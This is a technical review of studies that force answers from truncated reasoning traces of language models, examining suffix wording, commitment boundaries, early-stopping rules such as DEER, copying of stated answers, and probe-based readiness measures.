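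Closing the reasoning block doesn't always stop the reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the closing marker partway through traces from four models. Sometimes the model kept reasoning in the answer section and wrote a second closing marker before it answered. In R1's 14B distill on MATH-500, this never happened after a marker the model had written itself. After an inserted marker, it was uncommon when the cut removed less than a fifth of the trace, but happened about 40% of the time when the cut removed more than nine-tenths. This is direct evidence that a model responds differently to an early forced stop than to its own.

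The rate varied a good deal between models. With one method of choosing the cut, it averaged 34% for QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Qwen, 16% for the 14B distill, and under 3% for both Qwen3-14B and R1's 1.5B distill. Qwen3's practice with empty blocks may explain its low rate. But in the experiments of Boppana and colleagues, the 1.5B distill's forced answers fell behind the probe more clearly than any other model's, so a model that stops when told to may still answer badly.

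Wang and Zhu leave the thinking block open when they force an answer, whereas *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) both close it first. Leaving it open may have lowered forced accuracy in thinking mode, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap in Qwen3. In non-thinking mode, the block is already closed before the working begins, and the gaps on MATH-500 are slightly larger. For the 32B model, the gap is 47 points in non-thinking mode and 41 in thinking mode, and for the 8B model it is 53 and 45.

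### The total-variation bound

Wang and Zhu's bound limits the gap to the total variation distance between the free and forced distributions. With P for free continuation, Q for the distribution after the suffix, and A for any set of answers, the distance is

d(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The correct answer by itself, {a*}, is one of these sets. The difference on that set therefore can't exceed the maximum:

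P(a*) − Q(a*) ≤ |P(a*) − Q(a*)| ≤ d(P, Q).

That is the whole proof. To see how it works, take the prefix from the f(x) = 2ˣ problem. Eight correct continuations out of eight are compatible with a true probability of 0.9, and the remaining numbers here are invented:

| Answer | Free continuation | After the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 65,536 | 0.1 | 0 |

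The gap on the correct answer is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is a lower bound on the distance. The distance is larger because the set containing both 256 and 65,536 has probability 1 under free continuation and 0.3 after the suffix, a difference of 0.7.

For this prefix, Wang and Zhu's experiment would record a gap of 1 instead of the actual 0.7. They keep only one forced answer, built from the most likely tokens, so the forced side would score 0 and the free side 8/8. On other prefixes the forced score would be too high. If the correct answer had a probability of 0.6 after the suffix, for example, the forced side would score 1. These errors partly cancel when averaged over many problems, but the published figures are strictly bounds on the distance between sampled continuations and a greedily decoded forced answer, and the difference in decoding method contributes to that distance. Sampling the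 forced answer several times as well would have given a true estimate of Q(a*).

The bound also doesn't explain why the distributions differ. The suffix may keep a model from giving an answer it already has, or it may cut off the reasoning that would have produced the answer. Both would increase the distance, and in both cases the gap should narrow later in the trace. Wang and Zhu count that narrowing as a confirmed prediction of their account.

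Their comparison of suffixes is more informative, because it changes the suffix and keeps the prefix fixed. They tried five on 100 MATH-500 problems per model at the 10% cut, and measured these gaps in percentage points:

| Suffix | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | GPT-OSS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Natural", with a box | 39 | 50 | 71 | 53.3 |
| Original, with a box | 45 | 51 | 68 | 54.7 |
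| "Soft", with a box | 45 | 49 | 76 | 56.7 |
| "Final answer:", no box | 63 | 62 | 83 | 69.3 |
| Bare number, no box | 75 | 56 | 94 | 75.0 |

Wang and Zhu ranked the suffixes by how far each seemed to depart from the model's usual text, and the mean gaps follow that ranking exactly. But they based the ranking on judgement, and none of the three models has its own gaps in that order. The first three means are within 3.4 points of each other. The means also don't show when two wordings draw different answers from the same prefix. The comparison does support the conclusion that suffixes without a box do worse, so the form of the request accounts for some of the gap. Because Qwen3 and GPT-OSS have public weights, a researcher could measure how unusual each suffix is by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens after each prefix. If the out-of-distribution account is right, less probable suffixes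 should produce larger gaps.

### Why GPT-OSS scored below chance

On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS's forced answers at the 10% cut were right 19% of the time, or on about 38 of 198 questions. Guessing at random among the four options would average 25%. Guessing would score that low between 2% and 4% of the time, so the result could be bad luck.

A likelier cause is that some forced answers weren't letters. If the model filled the box with a number or the text of an option, an exact-match grader would mark it wrong. If a quarter of GPT-OSS's outputs weren't letters and the others were random guesses, it would score 19%. In the tests by Boppana and colleagues, its early forced answers on GPQA-Diamond also started near chance, and their rescaling meant that an output in the wrong format could not lower that score in the same way. GPT-OSS therefore seems to have little basis for answering these questions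 without reasoning, and formatting could explain why its score here was below chance.

The model's message format makes this more plausible. GPT-OSS writes its reasoning in a message on the "analysis" channel and its answer in a separate message on the "final" channel. OpenAI warns that the model will not work correctly outside this format. Wang and Zhu's suffix asks for the final answer while the reasoning message is still open. One of their MATH-500 results also suggests a formatting problem. GPT-OSS got none of the 100 problems right with the bare-number suffix and 26 right with the original suffix. Both suffixes were added to the same prefixes, so the difference did not come from what the model had worked out by the cut.

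Wang and Zhu think GPT-OSS's 70-point gap on MATH-500 suggests that the gap grows with the model's confidence, but formatting may have inflated the MATH-500 figure. They could check this by counting how many of the forced GPQA-Diamond answers are letters, then repeating the test with the reasoning message closed and a final message opened.

### Recoverable does not mean already computed

The paper's subtitle is "Models Know the Answer Before They Can Say It". Free continuation can't show this, because the model can still compute the answer after the cut. From the 10% cut on MATH-500, the continuations of Qwen3-32B in thinking mode averaged 2,276 tokens, compared with 2,163 left in the original traces, so the model did about as much further work as it would have done without the cut. It could have reached the right answer every time without having computed any part of it before the cut.

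Comparing continuations with fresh attempts measures how much the prefix helps. On the MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B solved in at least one of four full runs, a majority vote over eight fresh attempts was right 87.6% of the time, and continuations from the 10% prefix were right 89.0% of the time, a gain of 1.4 points. The comparison slightly favours starting from scratch, because a majority vote is usually more accurate than the average single attempt, which is what the 89.0% measures. The gain grew to 6.4 points at the halfway cut. In the finer run, free continuations were already right about 90% of the time after 2% of the trace, or about 60 tokens, which is barely enough to restate the problem.

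Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the prefix's tokens with random ones. At the 10% cut, free accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%, and they conclude that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. A simpler explanation is that the early prefix contained little the model needed. The same replacement at the halfway cut lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 88.5%, as one would expect if the longer prefix contained more useful work.

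Koh and colleagues found evidence that reasoning after a cut can affect the answer. They made the 14B distill attend more strongly to the inserted closing marker, and most of the runs that had previously continued reasoning no longer did. Accuracy on those runs fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH-500, and from 84.1% to 68.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose slightly on the runs that had already stopped properly, so the intervention did not simply damage the model.

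Wang and Zhu argue that the prefix is essential on GPQA-Diamond. They report that majority votes over eight attempts from scratch scored 20 to 37 points below their early-stopping method, which votes among continuations of a prefix. But the from-scratch baseline looks faulty, because Qwen3-32B in thinking mode scored 81% in a single full run and only 53% in a vote over eight, and voting shouldn't lower accuracy by 28 points. A tighter token limit on the fresh attempts would explain the drop. In another comparison in the paper, restricted to solvable questions, the 10% prefix adds 0.2 to 3.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, depending on the model, and half the trace adds 4.7 to 8.8. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, half the trace adds 5.9 points on GPQA-Diamond and 6.4 on MATH-500, so the evidence that the prefix matters more on the harder benchmark rests mostly on the doubtful baseline.

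Most of the gap at the 10% cut probably reflects reasoning the model had not yet done. Forced accuracy on the 50 problems hardly changed between 2% and 10% of the trace, which suggests that it measured what the model could do with almost no reasoning. Cases where the model has an answer that forcing fails to draw out are more likely to occur later in the trace. One candidate is the sum whose forced answer kept the wrong sign until 80%. Confirming such a case would require a probe on the same prefix, but Wang and Zhu only compare their results with published probe results from other models.

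### Free continuation as a reference

Free continuation is still the right reference for where a trace is heading, though a noisy one with only eight samples. Wang and Zhu define "commitment" as the first cut where at least six of eight continuations are correct, or seven for Qwen3 in non-thinking mode. On MATH-500, it falls on average between 25% and 48% of the way through the trace. This report calls this answer readiness, and taking the first of nine cuts that meets the threshold makes it look early. If a model has an even chance of solving a problem from every cut, a batch of eight has at least six correct answers about 14% of the time, but at least one of nine independent batches does so about 75% of the time.

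Readiness by this measure can also disappear later in the trace. On MATH-500, free accuracy for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode fell from 81% at the halfway cut to 68% at the 90% cut. Wang and Zhu suggest that later reasoning disturbs an answer the model already had, but the length limit on continuations may also explain part of the drop. In at least one of their analyses, they capped each continuation at twice the length of the remaining trace, which at the 90% cut would leave fewer than 600 tokens on average. A model that used those tokens to check its work could run out before giving an answer, and the continuation would count as wrong.

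Their main measure also scores continuations against the correct answer, so it doesn't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one. In a smaller run, they compared the continuations with each other instead. For four of ten GPQA-Diamond questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong in thinking mode, at least six of eight continuations already agreed on an answer at the 10% cut. A probe trained on final answers could correctly predict the final answers of those traces even though the main measure counted them as unready.

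## Asking the same unfinished trace in different words

Wang and Zhu's averages don't show how often two suffixes lead to different answers from the same prefix. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested this in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* by adding two suffixes to the same prefix and comparing the answers.

Mo and colleagues had each model write one complete trace per problem and forced answers afterwards from prefixes of the stored text, so forcing couldn't affect the rest of the trace. They forced an answer every 64 tokens and capped each answer at 32 tokens. They used two suffixes to force answers. One only opened a box for the answer, and the other, the Certaindex suffix, was worded as if the model had suddenly got the answer. The models were Qwen3-8B and R1's 7B distill, and the problems came from MATH-500 and two small sets of competition problems, AMC23 and AIME24.

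The two suffixes produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Across all 46,360 pairs, one suffix was right only 0.9 percentage points more often than the other, so the disagreement doesn't come from one suffix being much less accurate.

### What the suffix contributes

If a model has settled on an answer, even a wrong one, it should give that answer after either suffix. At an early cut point, the model has done the same work whichever suffix follows, but about half the time that work doesn't determine the forced answer, which then depends on the suffix or chance. In the coat trace, adding "The answer is" straight after "60" produces C. A suffix such as "After both reductions, the customer pays" might lead the model to include the till discount and answer B.

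This limits how often forced answers can agree with anything else. When the two suffixes give different answers, at most one can match the final answer, so early forced answers can match it at most 46% + 54%/2 = 73% of the time, averaged over the two suffixes. The same limit applies to agreement with a hidden-state probe. The probe reads the prefix before a suffix is added, so it has one output per prefix and must disagree with at least one of the two forced answers whenever they differ. No probe can therefore avoid some disagreement with forcing early in a trace.

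Mo and colleagues conclude that an early forced answer is not already in the trace. The 54% probably overstates this a little. Even in the final third, where most traces have reached their answer, 16% of pairs differ, so some of the disagreement must come from formatting or other quirks of the suffixes. If the forced answers involved random sampling, using the same suffix twice would also sometimes give different answers, and measuring how often would give a useful baseline. A small change in wording can also change the top answer when two candidates are nearly tied.

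The model may also have an answer that both suffixes fail to draw out, each in its own way. Comparing suffixes can't rule this out. A probe on the same prefixes could help, and it would be possible to train one because both models are open, but Mo and colleagues did not.

Wording mattered less in *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026), which tested VL-Rethinker, a model that reasons about images. The test forced an answer after every line of the model's traces and recorded the first point at which the forced answer was correct. The problems ranked in much the same order on this measure with either of two suffixes, although changing the suffix lowered the correlation more than changing the random seed did. But the suffixes were near-synonyms ("I suddenly got the answer" and "I got it now") and ended with the same answer box. The measure also ignores wrong answers,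 so two suffixes could produce different wrong answers at every point before the first correct one and still correlate perfectly.

### Placeholders and stray letters

Two annotators labelled 134 cases in which successive forced answers gave the same wrong value, to find out what those early answers were. All the cases came from one run of the 7B distill on MATH-500.

| Label | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
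| The model had not converged on an answer | 76 | 56.7% |
| The model had settled on a wrong value | 33 | 24.6% |
| The answer was an artefact of the format | 25 | 18.7% |

The first group mixes intermediate results with guesses and placeholders, so it doesn't show how often a forced answer is the latest number in the working, as in the coat trace. The shares may also not hold more widely, because the experiment was exploratory, limited traces to 3,072 tokens, and counted short runs of agreement, where Mo and colleagues say unconverged answers are most common.

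Placeholders can last through much of a trace. On one problem, whose answer is −24/25, the forced answer was 0 for the first 27 readings, up to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. The next eight readings were "B", although the problem has no answer options. The correct answer appeared at token 2,304, but the next 14 readings were letters again. It returned at token 3,264 and stayed, and the trace itself ended on the correct answer.

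The zeros are placeholders the model gives when it has no answer yet, whereas a stray letter may hide an answer it does have. The 14 letters more likely hid an answer, since the same suffix had just produced the correct one. Another problem asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. From token 384 to token 1,600, all 20 forced answers were "D", and the correct 1/8 appeared only at the last reading. The distill gets about 90% of MATH-500 right, so it seems unlikely that it needed 1,600 tokens to work out 3/24.

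On multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues used suffixes chosen to make the model answer with a letter. Such suffixes reduce format artefacts but not placeholders, because a letter given immediately may still be a guess. Boppana and colleagues used only one suffix each for R1 and GPT-OSS, so their accuracy curves don't show how much the results depend on the suffix's wording.

### Why repeated answers are not votes

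An obvious remedy is to wait until several successive forced answers agree. Certaindex uses a rule of this kind to stop traces early. Mo and colleagues applied a simple version to 1,500 traces from the 7B distill on MATH-500, stopping each trace once three forced answers in a row agreed and none came with a hedge such as "wait". The answers at those stops were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same traces ran to completion. In 736 of the traces, three forced answers in a row agreed with each other but differed from the final answer, and 84% of those traces ended up correct.

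Requiring more agreement helps, at a price. These figures cover both models and all three sets of problems:

| Agreeing answers required | Stops on an answer the trace later dropped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

So agreement is some evidence that an answer will last. After 12 matching readings, about nine stops in ten gave the answer on which the trace would have ended. But the errors were costly. Of the 216 stops on an answer that the trace later dropped, 155 replaced a right final answer with a wrong one, and only 16 did the reverse. (Most traces end correct, so some imbalance is to be expected.)

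In the trace with the 27 zeros, each reading used the same suffix and extended the previous prefix by 64 tokens, so most of what led the model to answer 0 the first time was still there the second time. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent readings would be. If each reading had an even chance of being wrong, 27 independent readings would all be wrong about once in 134 million tries, and they would agree on the same wrong value even less often.

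Self-consistency avoids this problem by sampling several separate traces for the same question and taking a majority vote, so a mistake in one trace doesn't carry over to the others. Free continuations from one prefix are independent after the cut, but they share any mistake made before it. Asking in two wordings changes the suffix but not the prefix. Mo and colleagues suggest requiring two wordings to agree before stopping, but they did not try it. They also did not vary how much the readings have in common, so their explanation rests more on the structure of the readings than on a direct test.

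They also say that agreement does track correctness once a trace has finished, but one of their two figures doesn't support this. When the last five forced answers were unanimous, they were right 90.4% of the time, about the same as the 90.7% for completed traces in general. Late agreement may show that the model has settled on an answer, but by this measure it gives no extra reason to think the answer is right.

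Caldarella and colleagues found a similar drawback when they stopped traces after a run of unchanged forced answers. Without early stopping, 10.1% of traces reached a correct forced answer and then ended on a wrong one. Stopping after five unchanged answers raised this share to 18.4% and lowered overall accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

### Reading the confidence as well as the answer

Forced answers can still work well as a signal for when to stop. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025) introduced a method called DEER, which forces an answer only at a reasoning boundary, where the model is about to write a word such as "Wait". It then computes a confidence from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the n tokens in this trial answer:

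confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If the confidence exceeds a threshold, set at 0.95 in the original paper, DEER stops the reasoning. Otherwise, it discards the trial answer and the model continues from where it left off.

Mo and colleagues ran DEER and 3,520 agreement rules on the same stored traces and judged them by three tests fixed in advance. The test with the strictest accuracy limit allowed a loss of at most 1 percentage point and required a saving of at least 10% of the tokens. DEER passed all three tests, while no agreement rule passed any. At its most cautious passing setting, DEER lost 0.33 percentage points of accuracy and saved 28.2% of the tokens.

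DEER differs from the agreement rules both in where it forces an answer and in what it reads from it. Mo and colleagues therefore tried all four combinations:

| What the rule reads | Where it forces an answer | Largest saving for a loss of at most 1 point | Change in accuracy at a 20% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Their own cut points | 0.2% | −6.2 points |
| Agreement | Reasoning boundaries | 3.9% | −10.2 points |
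| Confidence | Their own cut points | 13.9% | −3.1 points |
| Confidence | Reasoning boundaries | 28.3% | +0.1 points |

Both changes increase the saving. Boundaries help partly because there are few of them, and every forced answer uses tokens. DEER forced about 9 answers per problem, compared with about 62 on the dense schedule. When Mo and colleagues didn't count those tokens, confidence did about as well on accuracy at their own cut points as at the boundaries, while agreement still did badly at both.

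The coat trace suggests why confidence helps. The suffix gives C a probability of 0.60. An agreement rule counts that as a full vote for C, as it would at 0.99, whereas DEER would let the model continue. Similarly, 0 could have been the model's top answer 27 times in a row with a probability of only 0.3 each time. Papers that report only the top forced answer omit these probabilities.

In these tests, DEER passed at thresholds from 0.97 to 0.995 but lost 5.9 points at 0.95. The tested version submits the trial answer as the final answer. A reproduction closer to the original gained 0.8 points on Qwen3-8B but lost 4.8 on the 7B distill, although the original paper reported accuracy gains on DeepSeek models. The confidence formula also makes an uncertain token count for less in a longer answer. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer are certain and the tenth has a probability of 0.6, the confidence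 is 0.6^(1/10), or 0.9502, just enough to stop at 0.95.

Stopping on confidence fails when the model is sure of a wrong answer. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, report that DEER lowered the accuracy of three Qwen3 models by 1.4 to 2.6 points over five benchmarks, which they attribute to overconfidence. At words such as "Wait", their own method gives the model the question and the trace so far in a separate prompt and has it score from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. Stopping only on the top score changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.4 points and saved 29% to 35% of the tokens, compared with 23% to 30% for DEER. The differences in accuracy are small, but they suggest that a model's direct judgment of whether its reasoning is complete can sometimes be more reliable than its confidence in a trial answer.

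### Copying an answer from the prefix

A model could also respond to a forcing suffix by copying an answer already in the text instead of inventing a placeholder. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to GSM8K problems in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. R1's 7B distill repeated the wrong answer 98% of the time, Qwen3-8B 73%, Qwen3-14B 48% and Qwen2.5-32B 1%.

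The smaller models could often have done better. Qwen2.5-7B got 99% of the problems right when the last line was removed, not counting extra minus signs as errors, but none when the wrong line was in place. In a milder version of the test, the same model followthe wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last step, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header above the question. Qwen2.5-3B was about as likely to follow a wrong last line at the end of its own solutions as at the end of solutions from elsewhere.

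Garcia's experiments on copying use complete solutions with an explicit answer line, which an unfinished trace usually lacks, so applying the result to forced early answers is an inference. An unfinished trace does contain text that resembles an answer, such as "the reduced price is 60" or "so D would also fit". If the suffix makes the model look for an answer in the text, the model may take the most recent candidate. Cutting the trace while the model was checking D would then produce D, even if the model had already settled on B.

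On this account, model size should matter. In the milder test, the rate of copying in ordinary Qwen2.5 models fell from 59% at 7B to 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. Copying is therefore a more plausible explanation for the weak forced answers of R1's small distills than for the late fall in forced accuracy in the 14B and 32B distills. However, the 7B distill copied far more than the ordinary 7B model on the same test, and the larger distills might also copy more than ordinary models of their size.

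*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) presents evidence against a simple copying account. Wang and Wei gave Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models complete chains of thought and asked them multiple-choice questions. Deleting every sentence that declared an answer had no detectable effect on accuracy on two datasets and lowered it by about half a point on a third. In one set of 1,500 questions, putting the sentences in random order lowered accuracy only from 84.2% to 83.5%. If models simply followed the last option mentioned, shuffling should have lowered accuracy more, since it can put any sentence last. When Wang and Wei replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the models chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time.

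The two sets of results are compatible. Garcia's models also did well when the answer line was missing, and went wrong when it contradicted the steps. A complete chain of thought usually supports one option throughout, so the model has plenty of evidence besides the last sentence. An early prefix may offer much less, which would make copying more likely. To test this, a researcher could take prefixes that end by discussing one option, edit them to discuss another, and force an answer from both versions. If the forced answer changes with the edit while free continuations still end on the original answer, the model is copying.

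## How the cut point changes the result

If a forced answer tends to repeat the latest result in the text, it could change from one sentence to the next, and a study with only a few cut points would miss most of the changes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) to answer after every sentence. The problems came from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, the AIME 2025 maths competition and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles. At each cut they closed the reasoning block, opened an answer box, and recorded the model's most likely answer and its confidence.

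### The largest jump in confidence

Let pᵢ be the confidence after sentence i, and p₀ the confidence before any reasoning. Scalena and colleagues define the commitment boundary as the sentence that adds the most confidence:

i* = the value of i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

Every trace has a sentence where confidence rises most, even if confidence climbs steadily throughout, so the boundary means little unless the rise is abrupt. It was abrupt in GPT-OSS's MATH-500 traces, where the largest gain was 4.6 times the second largest in the median trace. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. It often came 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma's traces and 43% to 68% of the way through GPT-OSS's. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values. Scalena and colleagues call the later sentences "epiphenomenal", meaning they have little or no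 effect on the answer, although words such as "wait" and "but" open sentences about as often after the boundary as before it.

The paper defines pᵢ in two ways. In the main text, it is the probability of whichever answer the model currently prefers. In an appendix, it is the probability of the first token of the final answer. If the coat trace moved from a confident C to an equally confident B, pᵢ would not rise under the first definition but would rise a lot under the second. Under the first definition, the boundary could fall at the sentence that made the model confident of C.

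Such confident but temporary answers were common in GPT-OSS's traces before the boundary. Separate traces of the same MATH-500 problem mostly shared them, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these answers are unlikely to be random noise. At least some could be intermediate results like the £60.

### The traces left out

Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This suits their definition, since a jump in confidence means little when confidence is high from the start, but it removes the traces in which other studies find the earliest readiness. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* also forces an answer after every sentence. In 50% to 68% of its multiple-choice traces, depending on the model,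 the answer never changed from the one given without reasoning. If half of a model's traces are ready at the start and the rest are ready 60% of the way through, the average is 30%. Dropping the traces that were ready at the start raises it to 60%.

The filter may also explain why Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than task difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues found a large difference between easy and hard questions. R1 could immediately answer many of the easy questions in the Boppana comparison, and the filter would exclude those.

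It should also remove most traces that end on a wrong answer, because confidence in the correct answer stays low. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines only wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was already the model's top choice by the midpoint of the trace and remained so at each later check.

### Changing the numbers on either side

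Scalena and colleagues tested the boundary by changing numbers in GPT-OSS's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 and forcing the model to answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The two conditions differ in more than where the text was damaged. When the researchers damaged text before the boundary, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had only damaged text. The model still had the whole undamaged derivation when the damage came after the boundary. A more balanced test would damage the first part and leave the later part in place, to see whether the later reasoning can restore the answer. If the boundary sentence states the answer, the damage may also change that number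 directly, and a model that copies it will be wrong regardless of what the earlier steps contributed.

The 72% is also lower than expected if the later text had no influence. This doesn't prove that the original sentences mattered, because a corrupted check might mislead the model even if the intact one would have had no effect on its answer. Free continuations from the boundary would test this more directly, because they would show how often further reasoning changes the model's answer.

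### Probes trained on forced answers

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to find the boundary from hidden states. At the end of each sentence, the probe predicts what forcing would produce: no confident answer, a confident answer that differs from the final one, or the final answer. The probe "fires" when it predicts the third outcome for two sentences in a row.

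Scalena and colleagues trained their probes on labels from forced answers, which already include the effect of the suffix, so some of the probes' agreement with forcing is built in. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may inherit the biases of forcing. The probes do predict the forced result from hidden states, even on logic and science questions after training only on maths. Testing whether hidden states would give the same boundary without forcing would require probes trained on the outcomes of free continuations.

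| Model | Questions | Fired early | Never fired | Fired exactly at the boundary | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | MATH-500 | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS | Other three sets | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 3–23% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other three sets | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 5–47% |
| Gemma 4 | MATH-500 | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 | Other three sets | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 25–36% |

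The paper defines the delay as a share of the trace in one place and as a number of sentences in another. The percentages suggest that it is a share of the trace.

It also reports a 98% detection rate for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, and it describes detection as firing within two sentences of the boundary. That is hard to reconcile with a median delay of 19%, unless the traces are only about ten sentences long. In the appendix, the detection and early-firing rates add up to 100% for all three selected probes, so "detection" seems to count any firing after the boundary, however late. A probe that fired only at the end of every trace would then score 100%. The delays are more informative, and they show that the probes often fire well after the boundary.

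Gemma's results on MATH-500 are also inconsistent. The probe never fired on 25% of traces, but the appendix reports no misses for the selected probe. One of these figures is probably wrong or comes from a different probe.

### Three rules for one trace

The largest jump is only one way to turn a series of forced answers into a single readiness time. Suppose the coat trace runs to 200 tokens, with a forced answer after every sentence:

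| Tokens so far | What the trace has just done | Forced answer | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | C | 0.30 |
| 20 | Restated the question | B | 0.40 |
| 50 | Worked out the reduced price, £60 | C | 0.35 |
| 80 | Taken off £10 to get £50 | B | 0.85 |
| 110 | Wondered whether the 25% already includes the £10 | C | 0.40 |
| 140 | Reread the question and ruled this out | B | 0.80 |
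| 170 | Checked the subtraction | B | 0.95 |
| 200 | Concluded that the answer is B | B | 0.98 |

The forced answer is first correct at 20 tokens (10% of the trace), but this is only a guess. The probability of B has its largest increase, 0.50, at 80 tokens (40%). The forced answer then changes to C, and only from 140 tokens (70%) onward is it B at every cut.

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first correct forced answer and calls every step after it performative. In this trace, those steps would include the two calculations that produce the answer. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) uses persistence, which it measures as the share of sentences the model needs before its answer stops changing.

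*Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) gives a real example from a pie chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. Qwen3-4B's forced answer was 107 at 1,235 tokens, but it later changed to 106 and stayed at 107 only from 1,573 tokens on. In 87.8% of the model's MATH-500 traces, the forced answer was correct at some cut before the end and stayed correct from then on. This began at a median of 21.1% of the trace's length. The median excludes the other 12.2% of traces, which makes readiness look somewhat earlier than it is.

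The persistence rule can place readiness too late. In the trace from Mo and colleagues where stray letters interrupted the correct answer, persistence puts readiness 960 tokens later than the first-correct rule does, although the model may have had its answer throughout.

The number of cuts also affects the two rules in opposite directions. More cuts give the model more chances to guess correctly, which moves the first correct answer earlier. They also give it more chances to produce a stray wrong answer later, which delays the point after which its answer stays the same. If a model has settled on its answer but 2% of its forced answers go wrong independently, four later readings will all match that answer 92% of the time, but 50 will all match it only 36% of the time. *The Image Still Has a Say* bases its 33.8% on five checks per trace, so an option had to lead at only the last three to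 count as settled by the midpoint.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* accepts a new answer only after it has appeared at several cuts in a row. On numeric questions, this rule reduced the average number of answer changes per Qwen3-4B trace from 7.15 to 1.64. The rule can run while the model is still reasoning because, unlike persistence, it doesn't depend on later cuts.

Brown and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict persistence instead, by teaching it to end its reasoning where its forced answer had stopped changing. They then compared prefixes with equal token counts whose forced answers were all correct. In pairs where one answer would last and the other would not, the trained model was more likely to stop at the lasting answer about 70% of the time. The original model did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Persistence is therefore partly predictable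 from the prefix, and position alone can't explain the result because the prefixes were equally long. However, the labels again come from forced answers.

### Correct at the start, wrong in the middle

A model's forced answer can first be correct near the start of a trace but not stay correct until near the end. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton gave addition problems with four- and six-digit numbers to versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from three stages of its training. Dalton forced an answer after each heading, sentence or arithmetic step, and tested each version on traces written by all three.

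The models could often give the correct sum before any reasoning, so for many traces the first correct forced answer came before the reasoning began. Accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable for much of the trace, and recovered near the end. At the halfway point, at most 18.8% of traces had an answer that stayed correct at every later cut, whichever model wrote the trace and whichever answered. At 80% of the way through, the highest figure for any pairing of models was 44.4%.

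These figures are low partly because the persistence analysis includes traces that ended in a wrong answer. Even at the last cut, only 40.0% to 84.4% of forced answers were right. The fall in accuracy also doesn't mean that the model lost an answer it had. A cut partway through an addition often comes just after the result for a single column, and Dalton suggests that this may shift the model's output towards intermediate values. The £60 in the coat trace shows the same problem, except that here the model could often have answered correctly if asked before it started.

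Dalton concludes that an answer can be decodable well before the model settles on it. The study's probes are weak evidence for this, because they predict carries and single digits instead of the whole sum. Two-thirds of the way through the trace, the probes for the carry into a column were right 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. The forced answers are stronger evidence, because those that were correct at the start often became wrong at later cut points.

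### Sentences, tokens and percentages

Cutting at sentence ends can affect the forced answer, because a sentence often ends just after stating a result, which the model may then repeat. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) instead cuts every 30 tokens, so the suffix sometimes interrupts a calculation such as "60 − 10 =". At each cut, it samples five forced answers and records the share that match the final answer. This shows when an answer is only slightly ahead, which you couldn't see by taking only the most likely answer. Brown and colleagues cut at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait", where the model has more often finished a line of reasoning.

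The boundary's relative position also depends on the unit of length. Scalena and colleagues calculate it as a share of sentences but describe it as a share of tokens. If a trace has 10 sentences of 30 tokens each before the boundary and 30 sentences of 10 tokens each after it, the boundary is 25% of the way through by sentences and 50% by tokens.

A percentage also depends on what the model writes after it has its answer. A model that reaches its answer at 500 tokens and checks it for another 500 is ready at 50%. If it checks for 1,500 tokens, it is ready at 25%, although it reached the answer at the same point. Gemma's early boundary could therefore mean that it finds answers sooner than GPT-OSS or that it spends longer checking them, and token counts would help to distinguish these. (For a closed model that returns only a summary, even the percentage refers to the summary's length.)

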